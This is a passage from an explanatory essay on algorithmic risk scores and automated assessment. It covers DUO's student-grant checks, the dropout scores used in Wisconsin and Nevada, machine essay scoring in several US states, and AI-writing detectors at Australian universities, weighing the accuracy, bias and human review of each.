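The minister suspended the score in the summer of 2023, after journalists reported that most of the students in the court cases had a migration background. He said that, until further notice, DUO would check only a random sample of students living away from home, "without any other search criteria", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*.

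Random selection gives every student the same chance of a visit, including those in student houses. It also stops staff from learning only about the people they already suspect. However, most random visits find no misuse. If 3% of students misuse the grant, as in the samples, inspectors will find about 45 cases in 1,500 random visits. At the 40% rate of the 2017 checks, they would have found 600 in the same number of visits, assuming the inspectors were right.

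The lower yield is easier to accept if DUO learns from the results. With 1,500 visits, it could estimate the rate of misuse to within about one percentage point. It could also test any new score on the same students before using it, and compare how often the score wrongly flagged students from different backgrounds. For that to work, inspectors would have to visit everyone in the sample, including students whom staff would have cleared at their desks.

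A random draw does not remove bias from the later steps. An inspector can still judge two similar rooms differently, and the person who reads the report can still see the student's name. DUO could hide the name at that stage and have two employees decide some cases separately to see how often they disagree.

Opinions differ on whether DUO should ever go back to risk scores. When the government apologised in 2024, it planned to develop a new risk-based method, and PwC recommended having researchers validate any such method and monitoring it for bias at every step. Amnesty International would prohibit risk profiling by public bodies unless they can guarantee that it does not discriminate. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism went further and advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services, citing DUO as an example, according to Advalvas'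 *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026). The commission worries that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a forbidden distinction. DUO's manual selection had the same flaw, so a ban that covered only data-driven scores would leave staff free to keep choosing students by rules of thumb.

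## Dropout risk scores in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to find pupils who needed help before they gave up on school. A Dutch inspector could find out within days whether a student lived at an address, but it took four or five years to find out whether a thirteen-year-old in Wisconsin would finish high school. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, a paper on how the department built DEWS, reports predictions for over 225,000 pupils.

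Most of these pupils were never likely to drop out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues report in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) that around 90% of the state's pupils graduate within four years of starting high school. In 2019–20, however, the rate was over 94% for white pupils and only 75% for Black pupils.

### From a pupil's record to a coloured label

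DEWS used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including the previous school year's absences, suspensions, changes of school and test scores. It also used race, gender, family income and features of the school, such as its size. The software tried dozens of algorithms and kept the one that predicted best, usually a combination of many decision trees, as in GeoMatch.

The department trained new models every year, but it used old data because it needed pupils whose graduation date had passed. It trained the model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 on data from children who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

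Each pupil received a score from 0 to 100 with a margin of error, which was about 3 for nearly everyone. Schools saw a colour next to the pupil's name:

- red (high risk) if the score plus the margin was below 78.5
- green (low risk) if the score minus the margin was above 78.5
- yellow (moderate risk) otherwise.

With a margin of 3, a score of 75 was red, 80 was yellow and 82 was green. About 11% of pupils were red and 6% yellow. Schools got a preliminary list at the start of the year and a final one once the previous year's records were complete.

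### What teachers were told

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guidance page for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists the inputs to the risk score as attendance, suspensions, moves, test results, the pupil's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes". It does not disclose that these attributes included race and family income.

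According to the page, a pupil with a score of 60 resembles earlier pupils who graduated 60% of the time. But Perdomo and colleagues compared scores with outcomes and found that about 80% of non-white pupils with a score near 60 graduated on time, as did about 80% of white pupils with a score near 35. A counsellor who took a 35 literally would have greatly underestimated a white pupil's chance of graduating on time.

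The department recommended, but did not require, that schools act on red labels immediately and look at yellow ones afterwards. It called the score a starting point for inquiry and asked staff to combine it with more recent information. Each school chose what help to offer, such as counselling or tutoring. In practice, counsellors mainly used the labels to sort pupils entering high school.

### Why most red labels were false alarms

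In 2023 The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, reported that the system did not work and might be worsening teachers' views of pupils of colour. Its follow-up by two pupils, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), states that the predictions were wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones.

The three-quarters figure can only describe red labels. Perdomo and colleagues report that just under 70% of pupils labelled red graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow and nearly 97% of those labelled green. For 1,000 pupils, these rates give roughly the following:

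| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Yellow | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Green | 830 | 805 | 25 |

Pupils labelled red were about ten times as likely as those labelled green to fail to graduate on time. Most red labels were still false alarms, because so few pupils in Wisconsin fail to graduate on time. The table also shows that more than a third of the pupils who did not graduate on time had been labelled green. These were exclusion errors, and a counsellor who worked only from the red list would have missed all of these pupils.

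The two sources seem to contradict each other on race. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores exaggerated risk more for white pupils than for others. A school that worked through the list starting with the lowest score would reach a white pupil before an equally at-risk pupil of another race.

Both findings can be true, because false alarms can be counted as a share of the pupils labelled or as a share of the pupils who graduate. Suppose the software gives a red label to 60 of 1,000 white pupils, of whom 45 graduate, and to 400 of 1,000 Black pupils, of whom 240 graduate. (The numbers of labels are invented.) The label is wrong for 75% of the white pupils who receive it and 60% of the Black pupils who do. But if 940 of the white pupils and 750 of the Black pupils graduate overall, 5% of the white graduates and 32% of the Black graduates once had a red label. This creates two problems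 that no teacher could detect from a class list. A Black pupil who will graduate is far more likely than a white one to have teachers who have read that she probably won't, and a Black pupil who needs help may still wait behind a white pupil.

The two pupils, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, attended a high school near Milwaukee and learned about DEWS only when a reporter called. Newton, who had three jobs and was taking college courses, objected that being called "high risk" does nothing to motivate a struggling pupil. This is good evidence of how the label feels, but it doesn't show whether the label made teachers give up on anyone. Perdomo and colleagues partly answered that question with their main test.

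### Comparing pupils on either side of the line

Red pupils graduate less often than yellow ones because they were at greater risk to begin with, so a simple comparison cannot show what the label did. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff between the two labels. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labelled red and one with 78.6 was labelled yellow, though they were almost equally at risk. If red pupils near the cutoff graduated more often than yellow ones, the red label had probably helped.

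They drew on nearly a decade of data, including about 215,000 eighth-graders whose outcomes were known, and kept those within one point of the line, in districts that opened the system at least once a year. With scores written as fractions, they fitted

graduated = α + τR + γ(u − 0.785) + βR(u − 0.785),

where u is the score plus the margin, and R is 1 for a red pupil and 0 for a yellow one. The terms with γ and β allow graduation to rise steadily with the score on each side of the line, so τ measures only the jump at the line itself.

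Neither the red label nor a move from green to yellow had an effect on graduation that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Among 1,888 pupils, the red label's estimated effect was an increase of 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated increase from moving from green to yellow was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

The best estimate is well above zero, however. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so around 7,000 a year were labelled red. If the 4.8-point increase applied to all of them, the labels would have produced over 300 extra graduates a year. The interval runs from about 140 fewer graduates to 800 more. It also makes it unlikely that red labels did serious damage by lowering teachers' expectations, at least near the line. Perdomo and colleagues' conclusions held when they looked only at non-white pupils.

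The test compares pupils labelled red with pupils labelled yellow, so it would show no jump at a school that helped both groups equally, even if the help worked very well. It also doesn't measure the label's effect on a pupil with a score of 20, whose teachers were probably worried already.

### Would choosing schools do as well?

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores. They trained one model on all the data, including data on individual pupils, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. They then compared the 11% of pupils whom each model rated most at risk in a test group of about 40,000. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the group chosen with individual data and 68% in the group chosen with only school and district data.

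They argue that if help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it works equally well for pupils who start at 61% and those who start at 68%. Both groups have plenty of room to improve. The pupils chosen on the basis of their school also had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

This depends heavily on how the help works. Each group contains about 4,400 pupils, so help that raises the graduation rate by five percentage points produces 220 extra graduates in either group. But if the help makes no difference to pupils who would graduate anyway and enables one in eight of the others to graduate, it produces about 215 extra graduates in the first group and 176 in the second, because the first contains some 300 more pupils who would not graduate without help. Tutoring for failed courses may well work this way.

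School-based selection also misses struggling pupils in good districts, as Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge. One in ten pupils in the test data were outside the school-based group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. They also report that five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Even raising the graduation rate at those five schools from about 70% to 90% would prevent only about 7% of dropouts statewide.

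I find the argument persuasive for deciding which schools should get money for smaller classes or better buildings, since nobody can give these to one pupil at a time. It does not help a counsellor decide which pupils to see. But a choice of schools is easier to review, because anyone can check it against last year's graduation rates.

### A warning that help can falsify

According to PBS Wisconsin, the Department of Public Instruction (DPI) said the scores were meant to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". Perdomo and colleagues therefore write that a red label, which predicts that a pupil won't graduate, should be a self-negating prophecy. If it works, the pupil graduates and the prediction turns out wrong.

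Dropout warnings look less accurate when schools succeed in helping the pupils they flag. Suppose 100 pupils have red labels and 35 of them would not graduate without help. A school that ignores the labels will later count 65 false alarms. A school that helps five of the 35 graduate will count 70. If a school helps all 35 graduate, every warning will look wrong, and somebody might reasonably propose scrapping the system.

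The middle case is close to what Wisconsin's figures would imply if the 4.8-point estimate held for every pupil labelled red. Help that worked could therefore explain only a small part of the false alarms, and most of the pupils labelled red would have graduated anyway.

Even after waiting years for the outcome, as in the Swiss trial, the counsellor cannot tell whether a pupil labelled red who graduates is one of the five or one of the 65.

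The model has a similar problem. When pupils who are often absent graduate because someone helped them, their records make absence look less risky in the training data. In principle, later versions could stop flagging the pupils who benefit most from help. With an effect as small as Wisconsin's, this would happen slowly.

### What a teacher can add

Teachers have newer information than the DEWS score, which relied on data from the previous school year and sometimes earlier. When the pandemic cancelled the spring 2020 exams, the department reused test results from the year before. The scores for eighth-graders in 2020–21 therefore drew on exams from sixth grade, while their teachers knew which students had stopped logging on to lessons.

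Staff could also see separate ratings for attendance, discipline, moves and test results, with published cut-offs for the first three. Students were rated high risk if they missed more than 20 days or changed schools more than once in a year. These ratings did not explain the overall score, but staff could check them against school records and ask about the reasons. Townsend had changed schools often, once because of constant bullying. A mobility rating would record that move but not the bullying, which a school could do something about.

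Her account is also a reason to be cautious about human judgement. A counsellor would not recommend her for advanced courses because her grades had been fluctuating, which is much the same evidence that a model would use. Newton, who knew her well, encouraged her to apply, and she took two and enjoyed them.

Teachers could also name the pupils they are worried about before they see the list, which might help the school find some of the pupils who are in trouble but rated green.

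It is more useful for a reviewer to ask about a student's present situation, such as why she has missed eleven Mondays. The school can find the answer this week and will know by Christmas whether its response worked. *DEWS and the Proposed EWIMS Dashboard* (2016) recommended that the department develop indicators of short-term change of roughly this kind.

### The trial in 73 schools

EWIMS stands for Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, a programme in which school staff meet to review signs of trouble. American Institutes for Research's *EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2020) tells schools to identify pupils by things that can change, such as attendance, behaviour and grades, and not by family background. Staff look for the cause, choose a form of help and monitor the pupil's progress, and they can check every step.

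In 2014 the US Department of Education began a trial of an early warning programme of this type in 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with about 38,000 pupils. About half of the schools, chosen at random, adopted it. According to a summary by Perdomo and colleagues, after a year the programme had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on the number of pupils suspended or the share with low grades. Bowers, who reviewed such systems for the OECD, reports that a later two-year trial in 41 schools found no significant difference in course failures or credits earned.

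These results give little support to the hope that visible indicators will solve the problem. Staff had warnings they could check and quick feedback on what they did, but most outcomes barely changed. However, the schools in the first trial struggled to put the programme into practice, and a year is too short to measure graduation. Even when staff know which pupil is in trouble and why, they still need the means to help, such as tutors or transport.

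Many schools that receive warnings may not act on them. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) examines a state score that leaves out race and income. In its survey, 48% of participating schools did not use the scores for most of their decisions about dropout prevention, and 39% used no data to decide whom to help. Only about 35 people replied, so these percentages are rough.

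Pupils in Montana who had a risk score were three percentage points more likely to graduate than similar pupils without one. Adopting the system made no significant difference to a school's graduation rate, but schools that updated their scores several times a year had rates 0.8 percentage points higher. Clausen and colleagues, one of whom works for the agency that runs the system, warn that none of these findings shows cause and effect. Schools that update their scores often are probably also more determined to prevent dropouts in other ways.

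Wisconsin switched DEWS off on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the state Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of staff and pupils. The letter did not mention accuracy or race.

### Nevada's score and the money attached to it

Nevada uses a dropout score to distribute money. Infinite Campus, which sells school records software, uses about 75 facts about each pupil to calculate this "GRAD score", which ranges from 50 to 150. Education Week (2024) reports that the score can change daily and that districts in several other states use it to choose pupils for extra attention.

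A 2023 Nevada law defines at-risk pupils as the 20% who most need help to graduate. According to The Nevada Independent, this meant those with a score of 72 or lower. The state counts these pupils on 1 October and adds 35% to the basic funding for each one, unless the pupil already has extra funding for special education or for learning English.

Nevada had previously counted every student eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches. Figures from the Nevada Department of Education show how much the change concentrated the money.

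| School year | Measure | Pupils funded | Total | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | School lunches | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24 | GRAD score | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | GRAD score | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

A false alarm in Wisconsin might give a pupil an unwelcome label. In Nevada it brings the pupil's district over $3,000, and wrongly excluding a pupil costs the district the same amount. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the state, found that Nevada's score marked 46% of Black pupils, 23% of Hispanic pupils and 9% of white pupils as at risk. The report argues that the score targets need more precisely than poverty does, but this assumes the score predicts graduation accurately. The report shows that pupils marked at risk have much lower test results, but it does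 not track whether they graduated.

No teacher reviews the list in the process Tanner and colleagues describe. Schools would also find the list hard to challenge because the company keeps the algorithm secret. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that the inputs include changes of address and immigrant status.

The list is also unstable. From one year to the next, 27% of funded pupils lost their status because their score had changed, and slightly more gained it. Washoe County's count fell from 4,912 to 3,147, which cost it about $5 million. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* argues that a pupil who improves with extra help loses the money that paid for it, which is another example of the self-negating prophecy. The complaint is fair, though nobody has shown how many of the 27% had improved.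 Some may have lost their place because other pupils' scores fell, since the at-risk group is always the bottom fifth.

A 2025 law ordered a review of the definition. The state still relied on GRAD scores, according to the December minutes of the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025), adopted in January 2026. One alternative is to count pupils who qualify automatically for free lunches because their family receives certain public assistance. Parents could check that for themselves, and only 12% of pupils would have lost their status in a year because they stopped qualifying. But Tanner and colleagues' figures imply almost 150,000 such pupils, so the same $200 million would come to about $1,350 each.

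## Machine-scored essays and AI-writing detectors

A teacher who doubts a machine's mark for an essay can check it the same day by reading the essay, whereas a counsellor in Wisconsin had to wait years to learn whether a dropout score was right. Many lecturers have also received estimates of how much of an assignment AI wrote, and they can't settle whether those estimates are right by reading the assignment.

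### How Massachusetts scores essays

Massachusetts uses software to score the essays in its annual school tests, the MCAS. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a guide from the state education department (DESE), explains how. Trained people first score thousands of essays. The software learns to imitate their scores, and the department tests it on further essays that people have scored. Each essay gets one mark for its ideas and another for its English, for a total of up to 7 in grades 3 to 5 and up to 8 in the higher grades.

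In grades 3 to 8, a person also scores 10% of the essays as a check. In grade 10, a person scores every essay alongside the software. Essays the software can't score go to a person.

In 2025 a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays. A Lowell elementary school teacher noticed in mid-July that some scores did not match the essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found that one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

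The teacher reported the problem during the weeks when districts can query preliminary results, and the state resolved it in early August. Anyone who reads a competent essay scored zero can see that something went wrong.

(The department said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. This is hard to square with its other figures, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.)

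### Why a 10% sample could miss 140 wrong scores

Pupils in grades 3 to 8 took the English tests between 24 March and 18 April, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Spring 2025 MCAS Tests* (2025). If the scoring errors were spread evenly across all the essays, the 10% sample would have included about 140 of them. Boston.com's account mentions the sample but not whether it revealed the errors. Even if it did, the wrong scores still appeared in the preliminary results.

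The sample could easily have contained the errors without anyone noticing. Ten per cent of 750,000 essays is 75,000. Suppose the software and the human reader normally give the same score 70% of the time. Even if they disagreed on all 140 misscored essays, their overall agreement would fall only to about 69.9%, too small a drop for an analyst watching the average to notice.

Looking at the largest disagreements would be more useful. If a third of the 140 essays were misscored as badly as the worst essay in Lowell, the sample would have included about 47 gaps of roughly six points. Two competent readers very rarely differ by that much, so these essays should have appeared near the top of a list sorted by gap size. The fault may have affected only certain batches, however, so the sample could have held far fewer than 140 affected essays.

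Crocker-Roberge suggested that a 10% check may not be enough for such important results. Checking 20% would show reviewers twice as many faulty scores, but these would still make up only 0.19% of the sample. Following up on every very large gap would probably help more and cost much less.

At five minutes each, people would need 62,500 hours to read all 750,000 essays. Showing teachers the essays beside the scores spreads this work widely, since a teacher with 25 pupils could read one essay from each in about two hours. But pupils whose teachers don't look at the essays in July don't get this check.

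### Which answers people read in Texas

Texas began using software to score most written answers in December 2023. Using only people would have cost an extra $15–20 million a year, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). (STAAR is the state's school test.)

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state and its contractor Cambium decide which answers a person will read:

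1. The software gives zero to answers that are blank, refuse the question, are mostly in Spanish or mostly repeat the same text. It does the same for essays of eight words or fewer and essays largely copied from the passage. These answers don't go to a person.
2. About 10% of the others go to human readers at random.
3. Answers with unfamiliar vocabulary or an unusual pattern of scores also go to people.
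4. So do the 10% of answers on which the software's score seems least likely to match a person's.

The human readers do not see the software's score, so it can't influence theirs. Their score then replaces the software's. In spring 2024, people scored 29% of about 3.2 million essays.

Cambium uses the random sample to test the software. One of its measures is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. For essay totals, Cambium requires a kappa of at least 0.7. It also requires the average machine and human scores to be within 0.15 standard deviations of each other. Every question met the criteria in 2024.

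This is good evidence that the software imitates human readers well on average. But the contractor tested its own product, and the tests left out the answers that got automatic zeros in step 1. In third grade, these were nearly 16% of essays, from about 56,000 children. Most of the zeros were probably correct, since few eight-word essays deserve any points. Still, if the copying rule wrongly gave zeros to children who quoted the passage at length, neither the random sample nor the low-confidence check would reveal it.

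### New Jersey's version of the rule

New Jersey introduced new tests in spring 2026, also from Cambium. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, people review answers that the software flags as "unusual" or "borderline", and the company expects human scorers to handle about 25% of responses. The state also promises regular checks that machine scores match human ones. SIIA's *Case Study Cambium Assessment Incorporated* (2023) describes random samples as part of the company's general practice, but the New Jersey spokesperson quoted by Government Technology gave no sample size.

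| | Share of essays or answers a person scores | How they are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | 10%, plus any the software cannot score | As a quality check |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | All | Every essay gets one human and one machine score |
| Texas | At least 25% | About 10% at random, plus unusual and low-confidence answers |
| New Jersey | About 25% expected | Unusual and borderline answers, plus quality checks of unstated size |

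The randomly selected answers matter because flagging tends to miss wrong scores to which the scoring program assigned high confidence. If New Jersey sends mainly flagged answers to human readers, it could have people read more than Massachusetts does in the lower grades and still know less about its ordinary scoring errors.

New Jersey's change may not reduce human involvement as much as teachers fear, because software alone scored about 90% of essays the year before. But around 2016, every essay received one human and one machine score, and a second person read it if the two scores differed widely. The state tells parents little about how essays are scored. The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* answers the question "How will writing be scored?" by naming the marking criteria.

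Steve Beatty, who leads the state's largest teachers' union, wants a person to reread the writing of any student who fails a machine-scored section. This would have caught the zero in Lowell. It would not catch essays scored too high, but a mistaken fail usually harms a student more than a mistaken pass.

Sometimes it is better not to use the software. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reports that New Hampshire, another Cambium customer, returned to human scoring in 2024 because the company had not yet trained its engine on the state's new essay questions. Spotting this risk of distribution shift did not require reading any essays.

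### What rescoring in Dallas shows

A Texas family or school district can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The state charges $50 if the score stays the same, and it never lowers a score. In 2025 the Dallas school district submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring, and 35% received higher scores. If the state charged for all the others, Dallas paid about $176,000, or $93 for each score that rose.

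The spending helped some pupils. At one high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 resubmitted tests, and seven pupils went from failing to passing. The principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50 themselves.

The 35% is not the software's error rate, because districts mostly submit tests that they think have a good chance of rising, and some of those tests already had human scores. Rescoring also cannot lower a score. If a second reader would score 20% of essays higher and 20% lower, simply because people differ, rescoring would raise 20% and make it seem that no scores had been too high. Across Texas, districts had submitted about 21,600 of more than three million reading tests by July 2025, and scores had changed on 28% of the submitted tests.

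A group of districts lost its court challenge to the system that month. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a person and the software agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is fair for a one-point difference, on which two experienced teachers might also disagree, but it is less convincing for Dallas's third-graders. Of about 450 rescored tests, 85% received higher scores, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. Ordinary disagreement between readers seems unlikely to produce so many large gaps, especially since 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring statewide also rose.

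Automatic zeros may be part of the explanation, since third grade had the highest share of them in 2024. This is only a guess, because the Dallas figures come from the following year. The state could test it by having people read a few hundred randomly chosen essays that received automatic zeros.

Schools can also gain points for reasons unrelated to the scoring engine. The Texas Tribune describes a review of more than 1.6 million exams in which 1.7% received higher scores after experts rescored short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, none of which the engine had scored.

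### What a detector measures

AI-written text is also a problem for scoring software. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports that an engine from the testing company ETS, where he is a research director, gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human readers did. The engine was trained on human writing, in which good grammar often goes with good reasoning, but AI can write polished sentences that make a weak argument. Supervision can stop students from using AI in tests, but universities also assign a lot of work to be done at home, and many turned to detectors.

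Detectors typically use one AI model to estimate how likely it is that another produced a text. University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) names two common clues, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity measures how hard the words are to predict. If a language model gives each of a text's n words the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, given the words before it, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n].

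Perplexity would be 5 if every word had a probability of one in five, and 50 if every word had a probability of one in fifty. Burstiness measures how much the writing varies from sentence to sentence. Predictable, even prose looks more like AI, but people write that way too, especially in subjects with standard phrases, such as nursing, where a student has few original ways to record a patient's pulse.

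The AI detector from Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism software many universities use, shows lecturers the percentage of a text that it attributes to AI. A score of 84% is easy to misread as an 84% chance that the student cheated. A high score also doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, because the student may have disclosed the AI use, as InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) points out.

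A plagiarism report is much easier to check than an AI-writing detector's result. It links a suspicious paragraph to a web page or an earlier essay, so the lecturer can compare the two. A language model usually writes a new paragraph rather than copying one, so the detector has no original to show. It can highlight sentences, but this only gives the same judgement in more detail.

### Six thousand referrals at one Australian university

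Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. These figures come from internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the broadcaster ABC. Deputy vice-chancellor Tania Broadley called them "substantially overstated", but the article gives no alternative total. She said the university dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, or roughly 1,500 cases if the ABC's total is right.

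That quarter is not the detector's false-alarm rate, because it includes cases unrelated to AI. An investigator may also dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of evidence, and an innocent student may accept a minor finding to get the matter over with.

Broadley also said that AI accounted for only about half of confirmed breaches. If 90% of referrals concerned AI, the other 10% could have produced breaches in at most 10% of all cases. AI breaches would then also make up at most about 10% of all cases, or around one in nine AI referrals. Many of the other AI referrals may have ended in a finding of "poor academic practice", which the university records but does not count as misconduct. If they did not, the 90% figure is too high, but in either case a referral was far from proof of misconduct.

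Australian Catholic University (2023) told staff from the start to treat Turnitin's AI-writing percentage with caution, especially below 20%, and to look for other signs. The university's *Introducing SAMMS*, a notice about a case system that started in April 2024, ruled out any case in which Turnitin's flag was the only indication.

Accounts differ on whether staff followed the rule. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone. Bergin reports that emails and other documents indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. When a paramedic student whose essay the detector had marked as 84% AI asked for further evidence, the university sent him the essay again without the highlighting.

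Even staff who obeyed the rule could do so with weak evidence. Australian Catholic University's *General Academic Integrity matters* includes correct grammar, bland expression and few typing errors among its signs of AI use. Much the same qualities make a text look predictable to a detector, so a lecturer who adds them to the detector's score is often counting the same fact twice, as the Dutch student grants staff did. The university's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* also suggests looking for invented references, which are far better evidence because a lecturer can search for the cited article.

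One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this was one reason she missed out on a post. The ABC saw emails in which students were asked for notes and internet search histories, a practice Broadley said had ended. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had been slow and said she regretted the effect on some students.

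The university turned the detector off on 17 March 2025, a move Australian Catholic University (2025) described as a pilot. According to Bergin, the university had found the tool ineffective and had known about problems for more than a year. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a blog post by the consultancy CAQA, lists the concerns as poor reliability, missed AI text, opacity to students and an inability to distinguish light AI help from fully generated text.

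Students were still suspected of using AI after the software was turned off. Lecturers could still refer them based on their own impressions. In September 2025 a student complained online about being accused of using AI to "create someone's heart rate".

### Whether teachers can recognise AI text

The University of Sydney's article summarises three tests of such impressions:

- Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) asked teachers to pick out AI-generated essays from among student work. Experienced teachers identified 38% of the AI essays, novices did worse, and both groups were overconfident.
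- Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI answers to five take-home exams at a British university without telling the markers. The markers missed 94% of them, and on average gave them half a grade more than real students' answers.
- Kofinas and colleagues (2025) found that experienced markers could not reliably separate human, AI-modified and AI-generated work even when told to look for it. Some marked down genuine work because it seemed too perfect.

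The first two figures measure how much AI text teachers miss, not how often they accuse honest students, and a cautious teacher who accuses almost nobody will miss a great deal. Kofinas and colleagues' finding is more worrying for honest students, because it suggests that suspicion alone can lower an honest student's marks. The University of Sydney has never given its lecturers detectors, so it also has an interest in defending that position. But if lecturers can't recognise AI text unaided, they can't use their reading of an essay to correct a detector.

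The University of Sydney warns that a detector's flag can bias a reviewer's reading of an essay by making tidy grammar look like evidence of AI use. It adds that a second detector does not provide independent verification. Detectors that rely on the same clues tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why an accurate detector is not enough

Some detectors may be much better than the one ACU dropped. Hao reports that essays from a range of AI models "can be detected with high accuracy", though he adds that developers must update the methods as new models appear. His article describes a study of essays for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. The article does not give the false-alarm rate, which matters most to an honest student.

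Even a very low false-positive rate can produce many accusations. If a detector flagged one honest assignment in a thousand, a university that scanned 200,000 honest assignments a year would flag 200 of them. As with the German dialect scores, the share of flagged students who are innocent also depends on how many others cheat.

Accuracy still matters. People accept results from breath tests and laboratories that they could not check themselves, provided that somebody has tested the equipment properly. A university could test a detector on assignments that its own students submitted before late 2022, which were almost certainly written by humans because fluent chatbots were not yet widely available. If the detector flagged none of 1,000, its false-alarm rate on that kind of work would probably be below about 0.3%. The university could test nursing reports and law essays separately.

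The University of Sydney observes that students who use AI every day may begin to write like it, so a detector's low false-positive rate on old essays could understate how often it would wrongly flag current work.

Like Togo's phone survey, the test would show how common mistakes are but not which cases they affect. A lecturer who receives 20 flags, and knows from testing that one is probably a mistake, can reread all 20 essays and still not know which one it is, because the text contains no record of who wrote it. If a mark were disputed, she could compare the essay with the marking criteria. She may not learn from experience either. A placement officer can eventually find out whether a refugee got a job, but when a student denies using AI, the lecturer may never find out who was right.

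Staff sometimes admit that the detectors are unreliable. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, quotes a student who was told at a misconduct hearing, "I know as well as they do how unreliable the detection technology is." The university dropped the allegation the week after the hearing.

### Evidence that does not come from the detector

To check an accusation, a lecturer needs information about how the student worked or what the student knows.

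| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| References and quotations | Whether the sources exist and support the text | People can invent sources too |
| Drafts and editing history | How the text developed | AI tools can generate drafts, and honest students may not keep any |
| Comparison with earlier work | A sudden change in style | Students improve, and may have had legitimate help |
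| Oral questions | Whether the student understands the work | Nerves, forgetting, or careful study of an AI text |
| A supervised task | What the student can do without AI | It does not show who wrote the original assignment |

Invented references are the simplest case because the lecturer doesn't need to prove that the student used AI. Submitting fabricated sources is a serious error either way, and the university can deal with it directly.

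Drafts are most useful to a student defending herself. A file that grew over three weeks, with false starts and a supervisor's comments, is strong evidence that she wrote the work. Missing drafts prove little, especially if nobody told students to keep them. The University of Sydney holds that it must prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities and can't treat silence or missing drafts as guilt.

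An oral examination is probably the best check for most disputed assignments. The lecturer might ask why the student chose one theory over another, or what a paragraph on page four means. The examination should take place soon after submission. ACU students told the ABC that they heard of the allegations at the end of the semester, by which time an honest student might well have forgotten the details.

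The examiner should also not know the detector's score. A university could mix flagged students with others chosen at random and tell the examiner only that each student needs a short interview. This would reduce the stigma and show how often unflagged students struggle to explain their work. Interviewing 6,000 students for 15 minutes each would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. That seems modest compared with thousands of investigations, some lasting months, although arranging interviews and questioning students fairly would add time.

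Some universities have stopped trying to establish who wrote coursework. The University of Sydney allows AI in "open" assignments if students acknowledge it, and uses supervised assessments to establish what they have learned. The University of New England planned to disable Turnitin's detector in February 2026 for similar reasons, according to a university notice. It does not restrict AI in learning tasks, and it uses assessments in controlled settings to verify what students have learned.

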